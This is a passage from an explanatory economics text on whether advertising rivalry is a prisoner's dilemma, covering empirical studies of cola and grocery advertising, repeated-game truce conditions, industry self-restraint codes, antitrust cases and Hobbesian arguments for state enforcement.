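If firms hardly react to a rival's burst of advertising, that is only weak evidence against the idea that they are caught in a trap. Suppose two firms in the contest model each spend the equilibrium budget of 25. If one raises its budget to 30, the other's best reply is 24.8. If it cuts its budget to 20 instead, the best reply is 24.7. So near the equilibrium, a trapped firm should hardly react to a burst of advertising by its rival. It keeps spending because of its rival's usual budget, and research on unusual bursts does not measure that effect.

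Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues (2002), in *Competitive Reactions and the Cross-Sales Effects of Advertising and Promotion*, found that a campaign or promotion generally leaves competitors' sales unchanged, especially in the long run. They concluded that this was because consumers did not respond, rather than because competitors defended themselves well. This result is harder to reconcile with the contest model, in which a firm that raises its budget from 25 to 30 cuts its rival's share from 50% to 45%. If real rivals lose almost nothing, a truce would prevent little business stealing.

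### Coke and Pepsi

Textbooks often illustrate the advertising dilemma with Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and some evidence supports the choice. Gasmi, Laffont and Vuong studied the two companies in the United States from 1968 to 1986. They compared several models of how the firms might compete, and in the one that fit the data best, advertising mostly moved drinkers from one cola to the other.

The answer was different in British data from 2010 to 2016. In *The Effects of Sin Taxes and Advertising Restrictions in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Abi-Rafeh, Dubois and colleagues (2025) followed more than 21,000 households that scanned their groceries at home and answered yearly questions about which programs and channels they watched. The researchers combined the answers with records of over a million cola commercials to estimate how much cola advertising each household had seen.

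They then compared households of the same type with similar viewing habits. Two such households might both like American sitcoms, but one watched *Frasier* and the other *Everybody Loves Raymond*, and the cola commercials in those programs differed from week to week. Advertisers can choose their audience only roughly, because agencies buy airtime in advance and television stations have some freedom over when each commercial runs. Differences in exposure between similar households are therefore partly accidental, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the commercials from the viewers' tastes.

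The table gives the estimated elasticities. Each column shows how sales of the drinks on the left respond to one brand's advertising. (Store brands did not advertise, and PepsiCo advertised almost nothing but Diet Pepsi.)

| Sales of | Regular Coke ads | Diet Coke ads | Diet Pepsi ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Coke | 0.115 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| Diet Coke | 0.054 | 0.110 | 0.016 |
| Regular Pepsi | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
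| Diet Pepsi | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.057 |
| Store-brand regular cola | −0.021 | −0.017 | −0.011 |
| Other sugary drinks | −0.020 | −0.017 | −0.009 |
| Other sugar-free drinks | −0.019 | −0.021 | −0.011 |

Regular Coke's advertising raises its own sales, helps Diet Coke about half as much, and appears to help Pepsi slightly. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on Regular Pepsi runs from 0.002 to 0.037, and the one for Diet Pepsi includes zero. But the stock example requires a clearly negative effect on Pepsi, about as large as the positive effect on Coke itself, and the data rule that out.

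The customers come from store-brand cola and from other drinks. Coke's advertising therefore expands the market for branded cola, but it is partly combative within the market for all drinks. Pigou might still have called it waste, since a household that switches from lemonade to Coke need not be any better off. But it is not a prisoner's dilemma between Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. In the model that Abi-Rafeh and colleagues built from these estimates, PepsiCo's profits before advertising costs rise when Coca-Cola advertises more, though each increase in Coca-Cola's advertising adds less than the last.

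The researchers used the model to simulate a ban on advertising sugary cola. Sales of regular Coke and Pepsi fall by 13%, but sugar from all drinks falls by only 2.7%, because many people switch to other sugary drinks or were drinking them already. Sales of the diet versions fall by 3.8%, although the ban doesn't cover them. They lose the spillover from regular Coke's commercials, and Coca-Cola responds to the ban by spending less on Diet Coke's commercials.

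The two companies' combined profits also fall, by an amount equal to 2.1% of consumer spending before the ban. Since the companies' margins in the model average about half the price, this is roughly 4% of their profits before advertising costs. They save the cost of the commercials but lose more than that from lower sales, whereas in the standard example a ban raises the firms' profits.

The profit figure depends on an assumption about advertising agencies' fees. The researchers did not observe the full fees, so they set them at the level that makes the companies' actual budgets the most profitable ones in the model. As a result, a company that overspent by mistake would look in the model like one paying a cheaper agency. The estimates of who buys what do not depend on this assumption, so neither does the finding that Coke's advertising does not hurt Pepsi.

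Britain may also differ from the United States of the 1970s. British television carries fewer commercials, and in this period Coca-Cola spent about £1.1 million a month on television advertising and PepsiCo about £0.2 million. Campaigns on this scale may remind people that they like cola, but much heavier ones by both companies might mostly compete with each other.

### Other products, other signs

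In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) used one method to estimate how television advertising affected sales of 288 large American brands of groceries and household goods. They matched sales in about 12,700 stores from 2010 to 2014 with the advertising that people in each area saw. For two thirds of the brands, they could also estimate the effect of the top competitor's advertising.

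The average effect of a rival's advertising on a brand's sales is close to zero, with a median elasticity of 0.003 and a mean of −0.003. About four in five of the estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the rest are split evenly between positive and negative effects. Chance alone would make only about one in twenty look significant, so some of these effects are probably real. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on the case, and that earlier studies are a poor guide to whether a particular rival's advertising will help or hurt a brand.

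Advertising for a prescription drug can help or hurt its rivals, and the type of product is a poor guide to which will happen. Shapiro (2018) studied television advertising for antidepressants by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar people see different commercials. He found that one company's advertising raised its rivals' sales, and that companies had a reason to free-ride on each other's campaigns. Sinkinson and Starc (2019) found that companies' advertising for statins, which lower cholesterol, took business from their rivals. One might have expected spillovers in both markets, because a commercial for either drug sends patients to a doctor, who may prescribe something else.

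### Does the spending pay?

Shapiro and colleagues also examined whether the 288 brands made money from their advertising. The elasticity of a brand's sales with respect to its own advertising had a median of 0.014 and a mean of 0.023. For two thirds of the brands, they could not distinguish the elasticity from zero. Earlier surveys of published estimates had reported averages above 0.15, but studies that find large effects may be more likely to be published. In experiments in the 1980s, a cable company showed different commercials to households at random, and the average elasticity for established products was 0.05.

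To find the effect of commercials on sales, the researchers removed the regular differences between stores, seasons and months, and used the remaining variation. Much of that variation comes from the way firms buy airtime. They buy as much as 80% of their airtime well in advance, often in bulk, and the rest where slots happen to be available or cheap. A brand may therefore advertise more in one city than in another for reasons unrelated to demand. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison across the borders of television markets, and the results were almost identical. They also counted effects on sales for up to a year after a commercial, which avoided the mistake Artzt warned about, of looking too soon.

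The median brand spends 2.8% of its sales revenue on television advertising. Raising that spending by 1% costs 0.028% of revenue and, at an elasticity of 0.014, raises sales by 0.014%. If 30 cents of every sales dollar is margin, the extra sales add margin equal to 0.0042% of revenue, so each extra dollar of advertising brings back roughly 15 cents.

The researchers calculated the return for each brand, week by week. With the same margin, a typical week's advertising returned 12 cents on the dollar at the median brand, and more than 80% of brands lost money on it. When they compared each brand's whole advertising schedule with no advertising at all, the median return was 43 cents on the dollar, and about a third of the brands made a profit. These estimates are much less certain, and for more than half of the brands the true return could be either a profit or a loss.

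The results cover established products, so they may not apply to new ones, and some brands may advertise for reasons other than sales. But in each calculation the researchers held competitors' advertising constant, so they measured what a brand would gain or lose if it alone changed its budget. Most would gain by spending less.

### Cutting alone and cutting together

In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that cuts its advertising alone does worse. In the contest model, two firms that spend 25 each earn 25 each. A firm that cuts its budget to 20 alone earns 24.4, although each would earn 30 if both cut to 20. At the equilibrium, the last dollar each firm spends just pays for itself. If firms are losing 88 cents on that dollar, they are not at the equilibrium, and something other than the dilemma must explain the excess spending.

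We can therefore tell the cases apart by asking what happens to a firm's profit if it cuts its budget alone and what happens if all the firms cut theirs.

| | Profits rise if all cut | Profits fall if all cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A firm loses by cutting alone** | Prisoner's dilemma | Advertising pays, for each firm and for all of them |
| **A firm gains by cutting alone** | Overspending by mistake, or for reasons inside the firm | Free riding on rivals' campaigns |

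Only the top left case calls for external enforcement of a limit, meaning a penalty or prohibition imposed by a party outside the game. In the bottom left case, a firm can improve its position on its own, so a law would be an odd way to correct its miscalculation. The bottom right case resembles the problem that farm levies address, where producers left to themselves advertise too little.

Real firms can be in two of these positions at once. Suppose that both firms in the contest model overrate advertising and spend 36 each, so that each earns 14. If one firm corrected its mistake, it would cut its budget to 24 and earn 16. If both corrected their mistakes, they would end up at the equilibrium budget of 25 and earn 25 each. Better measurement would not raise their earnings any further. Each could earn 50 if neither advertised, but that would take an agreement or a ban.

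For grocery brands, the part that a ban could recover looks small. A firm that maximizes its own profit spends a fraction of its margin equal to its own advertising elasticity, which is also what lies behind Schmalensee's formula. With an elasticity of 0.014, that is 1.4% of the margin. The median brand's advertising takes up about 9% of a 30% margin, or more than six times as much. These figures treat the elasticity as the same at every level of spending, which is probably not quite true, but the gap is wide. If the brands cut their budgets to the level that pays each of them, at most 1.4% of the margin would be left for a truce to save. (In the contest model, it is 50%.)

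Experiments with search advertising give a more direct test, because a company can switch off its advertisements and measure the effect. People who search for a company's name are usually looking for that company, and its free link tends to appear near the top of the results, yet companies still pay for an advertisement above it. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) reported that when eBay stopped buying advertisements on searches for its own name, almost all of the people who would have clicked on the advertisement clicked on the free link instead. eBay had been paying for visits it would mostly have received anyway, and it could stop without its rivals doing the same.

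Name searches can also become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 100 people search for a shop's name, each is worth 1 to the shop, and an advertisement costs 4. If no rival advertises on the name, the shop's advertisement brings in perhaps 1 extra customer, so it isn't worth buying. If a rival buys the top position and takes 10 customers, an advertisement that wins them back is worth buying. When two shops advertise on each other's names and both defend their own, each pays for two advertisements and neither gains any customers. If an experiment finds no benefit from advertising when rivals stay away, that result may not hold once rivals start advertising on the name.

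Golden and Horton (2020) measured how a company's search advertising affected both the company and its closest competitor. The company suspended its ads in randomly chosen parts of the United States shortly before the two merged, and the merger gave the researchers both companies' data. The company lost customers, but fewer than an ordinary analysis of its sales data would have predicted. Its advertising had little effect on the competitor, even on searches for the advertiser's name.

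### Why the overspending lasts

Shapiro and colleagues used the same commercial data the firms can buy, so the firms are unlikely to know something the researchers missed. The researchers suggest that managers fear for their careers if a campaign they approved turns out to have lost money. Conventional wisdom may also lead managers to discount poor results. At an elasticity of 0.15, the figure in the older surveys, an extra dollar spent advertising the median brand would bring back about $1.60. Managers and industry insiders told the researchers that these explanations were plausible.

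Simple statistics can also lead a firm to overestimate the effect of its advertising. Without corrections for store, season and month, the study's median elasticity was 0.030, about twice the corrected figure. Because the firm advertises more when demand is high, an analyst who simply compares weeks of heavy and light advertising will credit the commercials with sales that would have happened anyway.

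Berman and Heller (2021), in *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, argue that competition may encourage such mistakes, even though one would expect firms with better analysts to make more money. In their model, each firm hires an analyst, who may be accurate or biased, and chooses the budget that looks best on the analyst's figures. Firms are more likely to replace an analyst when profits are low. Where one firm's advertising hurts its rivals and makes their campaigns less worthwhile, the firms end up with analysts who overrate advertising. They spend more than they would in the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and all of them earn less.

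The reason is that a firm known to spend heavily discourages its rivals. Suppose a firm running x minutes of commercials while its rival runs y minutes earns x × (12 − x − y) from them after paying for airtime. With accurate analysts, both firms run 4 minutes and earn 16. Now suppose an analyst overrates advertising and uses 15 instead of the true 12 in the formula. The table shows what the firms actually earn once their budgets have settled.

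| | B's analyst is accurate | B's analyst overrates advertising |
|---|---|---|
| A's analyst is accurate | A 16, B 16 | A 9, B 18 |
| A's analyst overrates advertising | A 18, B 9 | A 10, B 10 |

If one firm has a biased analyst and its rival has an accurate one, the firm runs 6 minutes, the rival cuts back to 3, and the firm earns 18 instead of the 16 it would earn with an accurate analyst. A firm earns more with a biased analyst whatever its rival does, so both firms use one and earn 10 each. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the firms are choosing analysts instead of budgets.

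In such a market, a firm that tests its advertising by cutting alone can reach the wrong conclusion. When both firms' analysts are biased, each firm runs 5 minutes. If one firm measures its returns accurately and cuts to 3.5 while the other stays at 5, its profit rises from 10 to 12.25, so the cut looks like a success. But the rival then finds advertising more rewarding and expands, the first firm cuts further, and they settle at 6 minutes and 3. The first firm now earns 9, less than the 10 it started with. In this example, better measurement would help only if both firms adopted it.

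An advertising arms race requires that rivals' advertising do real harm and that rivals respond when a firm cuts back. For ordinary grocery brands, the evidence is against both, since a competitor's advertising has about zero effect on average and most competitors do not react. Managers' careers and bad statistics therefore seem likelier explanations for why these brands overspend, and a brand that cut its budget could probably keep the savings. In a market with a few heavy advertisers and strong business stealing, a firm would be wise to test the cut in some regions first, for long enough to see how its rivals respond there and what happens to its own sales.

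## Why don't the firms simply agree to stop?

Suppose the two firms from the opening example meet, and each promises to cancel its campaign. The promises don't change the payoffs. Each firm still earns 10 more by advertising, whether or not it believes the other, so both advertise. A contract that fined a firm more than 10 for advertising would work, but only if a court were willing to collect the fine.

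Real firms have another reason to keep their word, which is that they will face the same rival next year.

### When the game repeats

If the game has no known end, a firm can base its advertising on what its rival did earlier. In a trigger strategy, a firm holds back until its rival advertises, and then advertises in every later period.

Whether that threat is enough depends on how much the firms care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor δ, the value today of $1 received one period from now. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If there is also a one-in-ten chance each year that the rivalry ends, δ falls to 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

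When both firms keep the truce, each earns R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the truce is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the two-firm table, the lowest discount factor at which the agreement can hold is (60 − 50)/(60 − 30), or 1/3. A firm that cheats gains 10 once and then loses 20 in every later period, so it would cheat only if it cared very little about the future. A discount factor of 1/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 200% per period.

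Punishing a breach forever costs the punisher 20 a period as well, so both firms would gain by ending the punishment. The threat does little to deter a firm that expects to persuade its rival to call it off. A shorter punishment is more credible. If the firms advertise for one period after a breach and then return to the truce, the cheat gains 10 now and loses 20 next period, which deters cheating if δ is at least 1/2.

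A slow response makes cheating more attractive. If the rival doesn't notice for four periods, the cheating firm earns 60 in each of them before its profit drops to 30. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.76. The result is the same if the rival sees the campaign at once but needs four periods to prepare its own.

A truce is harder to keep in the contest model because a firm that advertises alone takes the whole market with a tiny budget. With n firms, T = V, R = V/n and P = V/n², so the threshold simplifies to n/(n + 1).

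| Game | δ needed if rivals respond after one period | δ needed if they respond after four |
|---|---|---|
| Two-firm table | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Contest, 2 firms | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Contest, 3 firms | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Contest, 6 firms | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Contest, 10 firms | 0.91 | 0.98 |

With yearly periods and 10% interest, up to ten firms could keep a complete truce if they responded to cheating within a year, but at most four could if they took two years to respond.

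Firms too impatient for a complete truce can still keep a partial one. Suppose two firms in the contest model, with V = 100, each hold their budgets at x. Each earns 50 − x, a firm that cheats earns at most (10 − √x)², and after a breach each earns 25. With a discount factor δ of 1/2, the firms cannot hold their budgets at zero, but they can hold them at 2.8 and earn 47.2 each. At x = 12.5, half the usual budget, a discount factor of only 0.26 is enough to sustain the truce. So rivals that still advertise may not be competing as hard as they could.

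Repetition makes a truce possible, but the firms may not reach one, even though it would leave both better off. If each firm expects the other to advertise every year whatever happens, both do best to advertise every year, so constant advertising is also an equilibrium.

### What makes a truce hard to keep

According to the formulas, a truce is easier to sustain when there are few firms, everyone can see the campaigns, and rivals can respond quickly. A breach is hard to hide on television but easier to hide in search advertising, where bids are private and a firm can show its advertisement to some people and not others. A firm that can't see its rival's spending has to guess from its own sales, which also fall in a bad season. Punishing the rival whenever sales fall would repeatedly break the truce even when nobody had cheated, but never punishing it would let the rival cheat safely.

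Even when a firm can see its rival's campaign, it needs time to respond. Firms buy most of their airtime well in advance, so one surprised by a campaign in the spring may be able to do little before the autumn. Long campaigns also build goodwill, and the firm that broke the agreement keeps profiting from it after its rival responds.

Entry hurts because a newcomer has made no promise and has no customers to lose, and a truce attracts newcomers by raising profits.

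In theory, a truce fails if both firms know when their rivalry will end. If it ends in 2030, neither firm has to fear retaliation afterward, so both advertise that year. Since that will happen anyway, neither loses anything by advertising in 2029, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real players don't always reason this way, as Alchian and Williams showed in their hundred rounds. But a manager who expects to change jobs soon may act as if the rivalry were about to end. If the chance of leaving is one half each year, the manager's discount factor is about 0.45, which is high enough to sustain a truce in the two-firm table but not a complete truce in the contest.

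### Restraint without an agreement

Economists call it tacit collusion when firms hold back without discussing it. Gasmi, Laffont and Vuong (1992) compared models of Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, including some in which the two companies colluded on price, advertising or both. They found some evidence of tacit collusion on advertising and weaker support for collusion on price. The evidence is indirect because it depends on which model best fits the companies' prices and advertising budgets, and a mistake in the estimated costs could look like collusion. Both companies advertised heavily throughout, so any truce was partial.

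Economists more often expect firms to hold prices up while they go on competing through advertising. A firm can match a price cut within days, but a good campaign takes months to answer and may be impossible to copy. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the three largest American cigarette makers for conspiring to monopolize their trade. Their list prices had moved almost in step for years, yet in the late 1930s they together spent more than $40 million a year on advertising.

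High prices also make the advertising race worse, because each customer is worth more. If two firms in the contest model agree on a price that raises the total margin from 100 to 150, each raises its advertising budget from 25 to 37.5, so half of the extra margin goes on advertising. With ten firms, 90% would. Fershtman and Gandal (1994) showed that colluding on price can leave firms worse off if they compete beforehand in investments that determine how much each will gain from the collusion.

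Software can also reach a truce on advertising. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulates two sellers on a site like Amazon. In every round, a simple learning program for each seller sets a price and bids for the single sponsored place at the top of the search results. Some shoppers look only at that place, and the others look at everything. Each program begins by acting at random and gradually settles on whatever has earned the most over time. It receives both sellers' last prices but only its own last bid, and it cannot send messages.

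The sellers' best joint plan is to bid almost nothing and let chance decide who gets the top place. When many shoppers looked only at the top place, the programs moved towards this plan, settling on bids well below the competitive level. The sellers' costs fell, and so did their prices, to below what two fully informed competitors would charge. When every shopper looked at everything, the top place had no extra value, and the programs colluded on price instead, charging about 1.70 compared with a competitive price of 1.47.

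The truce on bids was incomplete. Where the top place mattered most, the programs captured roughly 30% to 40% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought, compared with about 80% when only prices mattered. They also learned slowly. On the standard settings, a program is still acting at random 1% of the time after 460,000 rounds, which would be more than 50 years of hourly decisions. (A seller could shorten this by training the program in advance or changing its bids more often.)

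Zhao and Berman then collected a year of data on more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon. Markets with more algorithmic pricing had lower prices where shoppers looked at few products and higher prices where they looked at many. This fits the simulation, but it is only a correlation. The researchers also had to infer which sellers used algorithms from how closely their prices followed the market average, and two sellers' prices can move together just because their costs do. Sellers' bids are private, so the data contain no direct evidence that anyone held bids down.

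### The distillers' code

American liquor companies openly agreed to limit their advertising and kept the agreement for decades. Their trade association's voluntary code ruled out radio advertising in 1936 and television advertising in 1948. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and the companies had good reason to fear what Congress might do if whiskey commercials reached children at home. So the code protected them from regulation as well as from an advertising race with each other.

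The distillers' rule against commercials on the air was easy to check because any commercial clearly broke it. A limit on a firm's total advertising budget would be harder to enforce, since outsiders cannot easily verify what the firm spends. But a rule about one medium leaves firms free to advertise in others, and the distillers went on advertising heavily in magazines and on billboards.

The broadcasters' association also barred liquor commercials under its own code. It dropped the code in 1983, after the Justice Department sued over other provisions that limited how much advertising a station could carry.

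In June 1996 Seagram broke the agreement by running a television commercial for Crown Royal whisky on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Liquor sales had been falling for years, and distillers complained that beer and wine companies, which had never signed the code, could advertise freely on television. The association responded that November by dropping the broadcast ban for everyone. The agreement did little to protect distillers from losing customers because their most important rivals were outside it.

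The defection was less profitable than it might have been because the national networks still refused liquor commercials. NBC agreed to accept them in late 2001 but dropped the plan a few months later under public pressure. Liquor companies advertised on cable channels and local stations instead.

### The Premier League's shirts

English football clubs have tried a similar agreement more recently. In April 2023 the Premier League announced that its clubs had collectively agreed to remove gambling companies from the front of their matchday shirts after the 2025/26 season. Eight clubs then had such sponsors, worth an estimated £60 million a year, according to Sky Sports' *PL clubs agree to withdraw gambling sponsorships on front of shirts* (2023).

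The league described the agreement as voluntary, but the government was preparing new gambling legislation. RNZ (2023) cited a report in *The Times* that ministers would leave shirt sponsorship out of their plans if the clubs acted themselves. So each club had to weigh the money from a betting sponsor against the risk of a law that would bind them all.

This differs from the standard example because the clubs sell the advertising space. The rival advertisers are the betting companies, and they made no promise to spend less.

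The clubs did keep the agreement. Until it took effect, they were free to carry betting sponsors, and 11 clubs had them on their shirt fronts in each of the last two seasons, Brown (2026) reported in *Premier League shirt reset opens door to finance tech and AI brands*. Keeping the agreement cost the clubs little. Eight clubs replaced betting deals worth £67 million with others worth £75 million, and the league's total income from shirt fronts rose by 8% to £444 million, according to Brown's *Premier League shirt revenues rise as clubs replace betting money* (2026).

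Viewers still see a great deal of gambling advertising. University of Bristol researchers counted 15,571 gambling messages in coverage of the opening weekend of the 2026/27 season, including seven live matches, sports news, radio and social media. Gallagher (2026) reported in *Premier League shirt ban leaves gambling exposure largely intact* that branding on sleeves and training kit had risen by 362%. The researchers estimated that removing gambling logos from shirt fronts had cut messages during live matches by 10.5%. One weekend is a small sample, but the estimate is close to the 9.6% of exposure that their previous report, *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League*, had attributed to shirt fronts.

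The prisoner's dilemma is about spending, though, not exposure. An analyst at Ampere Analysis, the firm behind the revenue figures, told Brown that betting companies had moved to sleeves and training kit but that their overall investment had "fallen sharply". If so, the companies may be saving money because of an agreement they weren't party to. No one has yet reported how their profits or the number of bets changed.

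The betting companies also have an agreement, the "whistle-to-whistle" ban, not to run television commercials during live sport before 9 p.m. The University of Bristol report counted 13,262 gambling messages during the restricted periods. Most of these may not have broken the ban, which covers commercials but not the logos around the pitch, so the companies, like the distillers, could keep the rule and still advertise.

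Companies without a British gambling license are not part of the industry's agreements, and they have moved into football quickly. Brown found in *Premier League clubs face sponsorship hit from gambling clampdown* (2026) that ten of the 20 Premier League clubs had sponsorship or advertising deals with such companies by September 2026, up from six over the summer. Entain, a licensed betting company, put the number at 11. The government has consulted on banning these deals and expects to legislate in 2027. Tupikova (2026) reported in *11 of 20 Premier League Clubs Now Carry an Unlicensed Gambling Sponsor* that Entain executive Stella David wants the ban at once, "even if that means clubs ordering new kit mid-season".

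Entain is asking the state to act where the industry can't, but it isn't asking for every firm to stop advertising. A ban on unlicensed sponsors would stop some of Entain's rivals from advertising and leave Entain free to continue.

### When the agreement is illegal

Firms could sign a contract to limit their advertising, but it might violate competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Firms that cut back without an agreement generally break no law, but their restraint is less likely to last than a contract.

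US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which the challenger must show that the agreement harms competition. The firms may then offer a justification, and the challenger may answer that a milder restriction could have achieved the same benefit.

Courts have allowed some agreements not to advertise and struck down others. In *Blackburn v. Sweeney* (1995), an appeals court held that two groups of lawyers had illegally divided the market by promising not to advertise in each other's territories. In the *Polygram* case, PolyGram and Warner had agreed to stop discounting and advertising their older Three Tenors albums while they launched a new one. The record companies lost, mainly because the agreement also covered discounts.

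The 1-800 Contacts agreements come closer to an advertising truce. The company is the largest online seller of contact lenses in the United States. When people searched for its name, rivals' advertisements often appeared beside the results, offering the same lenses for less. 1-800 Contacts claimed that this infringed its trademark, and between 2004 and 2013 it settled with thirteen rivals and signed a similar agreement with a fourteenth company. The parties agreed not to bid on each other's names in search engines' advertising auctions, and to tell the search engines not to show their advertisements to people who searched for those names. They could still bid on general terms such as "contact lenses".

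A truce like this would have helped the two shops in the earlier example of name searches. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ruled by three votes to one in 2018 that the agreements were illegal. The FTC objected that they kept shoppers from learning about cheaper lenses and lowered the price 1-800 Contacts paid for its keywords. Paying less for advertising is the purpose of a truce in the two-firm example, but the FTC saw it as a sign that bidders had stopped competing.

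An appeals court threw the ruling out in *1-800-Contacts, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The judges held that agreements to protect trademarks are usually good for competition, so the FTC could not presume that these were harmful. It had to prove harm under the rule of reason, but it had no study of lens prices after the agreements took effect. The FTC had shown that 1-800 Contacts paid less for certain keywords, but not that the agreements had harmed search advertising as a whole. It had also proposed a milder rule, under which rivals could advertise if they clearly identified themselves, but the judges found that the FTC had not considered how the firms would enforce it.

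*Second Circuit upholds settlement agreements among competitors*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, takes the decision to mean that rivals may now presumably limit bidding on each other's names when they settle trademark disputes. This opening is narrow, because firms that only want to save money on advertising have no trademark claim to settle, and the appeals court said it would look harder at trademark terms attached to an otherwise illegal agreement.

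It also isn't clear that the rivals wanted a truce. 1-800 Contacts charged more than other online sellers and made most online sales, so it had far more customers to lose to advertisements on its name than its smaller rivals did. The law professor Eric Goldman (2021), in *Want to engage in anti competitive trademark bullying*, argued that the company had sued rivals to punish them for competing on price, even when the lawsuits made no financial sense. One rival, Lens.com, said that it had spent at least $1.4 million defending itself. Like a trigger strategy, lawsuits on that scale can make a firm's threat believable by showing that it will bear the cost of carrying it out.

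The judges saw the rivals' reluctance as a point in favor of the agreements. In a footnote, they noted that the rivals would have advertised if the settlements had let them, and contrasted this with firms that divide up a market because it helps "both of their bottom lines". Firms in a prisoner's dilemma fit both descriptions, since each would advertise if the agreement allowed it and both gain by agreeing not to. Their pact therefore looks more like the kind courts condemn the more it benefits them all.

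Competition law doesn't stop every agreement to limit advertising. The distillers kept theirs for sixty years, perhaps because it covered only broadcasting and they could point to a public purpose. But firms that make such an agreement risk prosecution, even by a government that might later ban the same advertising. When the American cigarette companies offered in 1969 to take their commercials off the air together, they asked Congress for protection from the antitrust laws.

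## Why is the state the classic answer?

Two firms that want to stop advertising need a way to make cheating unprofitable. Their own retaliation may be too slow or too weak, and competition law may void a contract between them. The state avoids both problems because it can penalize advertising, collect the penalty by force, and apply it to firms that never agreed to stop.

The general argument for state enforcement is much older than game theory. Here it is with the figures from the two-firm table.

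1. Each firm would rather that neither advertised than that both did, since it earns 50 instead of 30.
2. Neither can get there alone. A firm that cancels its campaign while its rival carries on drops from 30 to 20.
3. Promises do not help. If the rival keeps its promise, a firm earns 50 by keeping its own and 60 by breaking it.
4. A penalty from outside changes the payoffs. If every campaign costs its owner an extra 15, breaking the promise brings only 45.
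5. Each firm therefore has a reason to accept the penalty for itself, because the penalty also binds its rival.

No firm would want a penalty that fell on it alone. A fine of 15 on firm A only would leave A with 20 and B with 60. A firm accepts limits on its own advertising so that its rival will be limited too.

### From Hobbes to the hockey rink

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked why people who love their liberty accept government. He wrote that covenants without the sword "are but words". People who each follow their own judgment "reduce their strength by mutual opposition to nothing", which could also describe two advertising campaigns that cancel out. Hobbes argued that bees and ants can do without a government because what is good for one is good for all, but people need "a common power to keep them in awe". They create it through the bargain in step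 5, a covenant in which each gives up the right to govern himself on condition that everyone else does the same.

Philosophers disagree about which game Hobbes had in mind. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* cites several who read him as describing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and others who see an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Hobbes did write that people keep the laws of nature when they have the will to and "can do it safely". Such people need only reassurance that others will behave. The firms in the table need more, because a firm that is certain its rival won't advertise still gains 10 by advertising. In this respect, the firms are a clearer case for coercion than the people Hobbes described.

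The economist William Baumol restated the argument in *Welfare Economics and the Theory of the State* (1952). Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist who opposed the argument, summarized it in a 1956 essay that the Mises Institute has reprinted in part. With a service such as national defense, each citizen would most like everyone else to pay while he pays nothing (60, in the firms' terms). His second choice is that everyone pays, including him (50), and his third is that nobody pays and there is no defense (30). Since he can't expect to be the only exception, he chooses compulsion for all, and Baumol concluded that the state's coercion is in that sense voluntary. In a later encyclopedia entry with the same title, Rowley, Schneider and Baumol (2003) call the arrangement paradoxical but hold that it can be rational. They apply the same logic to taxes and traffic congestion.

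Rothbard thought that "voluntary coercion" was absurd. He argued that people who would rather pay for a service than do without it will pay without being forced. This leaves out the outcome in which one person pays and the others don't. A firm prefers the 50 it gets when neither firm advertises to the 30 it gets when both do, but if it stops alone, it gets only 20. Its refusal to stop alone is therefore no evidence that it would dislike a rule that stopped both. Rothbard also claimed that people free-ride only because the state provides services without charging each user, but the two firms are trapped without any state involved. He was more convincing when he pointed out that a majority is not everybody, since if even one person would rather have no coercion, not everyone has chosen it.

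The economist Mancur Olson applied the reasoning to groups of all kinds in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes his claim that self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small or "there is coercion or some other special device". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes Olson's problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

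Heavy advertisers usually form a small group, but Olson's exception for small groups doesn't apply in the two-firm table. The exception covers groups in which one member gets so much of the benefit that it will bear the whole cost itself. In the table, a firm that cancels its campaign saves 20 but loses 30, all of which goes to its rival. Being in a small group helps the firms only indirectly, by making it easier to watch each other and negotiate.

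In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined herders who share a pasture. Each gets the whole gain from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage, so they add cows until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought that appeals to conscience would reward people who had none, and he recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", the phrase that people remember. He added that people don't have to enjoy the coercion, just as they don't enjoy taxes. He mentioned advertisers as polluters of the airwaves and the view, not as people stuck in a commons of their own.

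Baumol's argument requires everyone to prefer the rule, while Hardin's requires only a majority to. The five steps do not apply to a firm in the minority that does better without the rule, so Hardin's argument needs another reason why that firm should obey.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), describes an example from hockey. After a stick injured the brain of the Boston Bruins player Teddy Green, *Newsweek* asked why players didn't wear helmets. One said it was foolish not to, but that he went without one "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. According to a column in the *Taipei Times* (2005), players almost always voted for a helmet rule in secret ballots.

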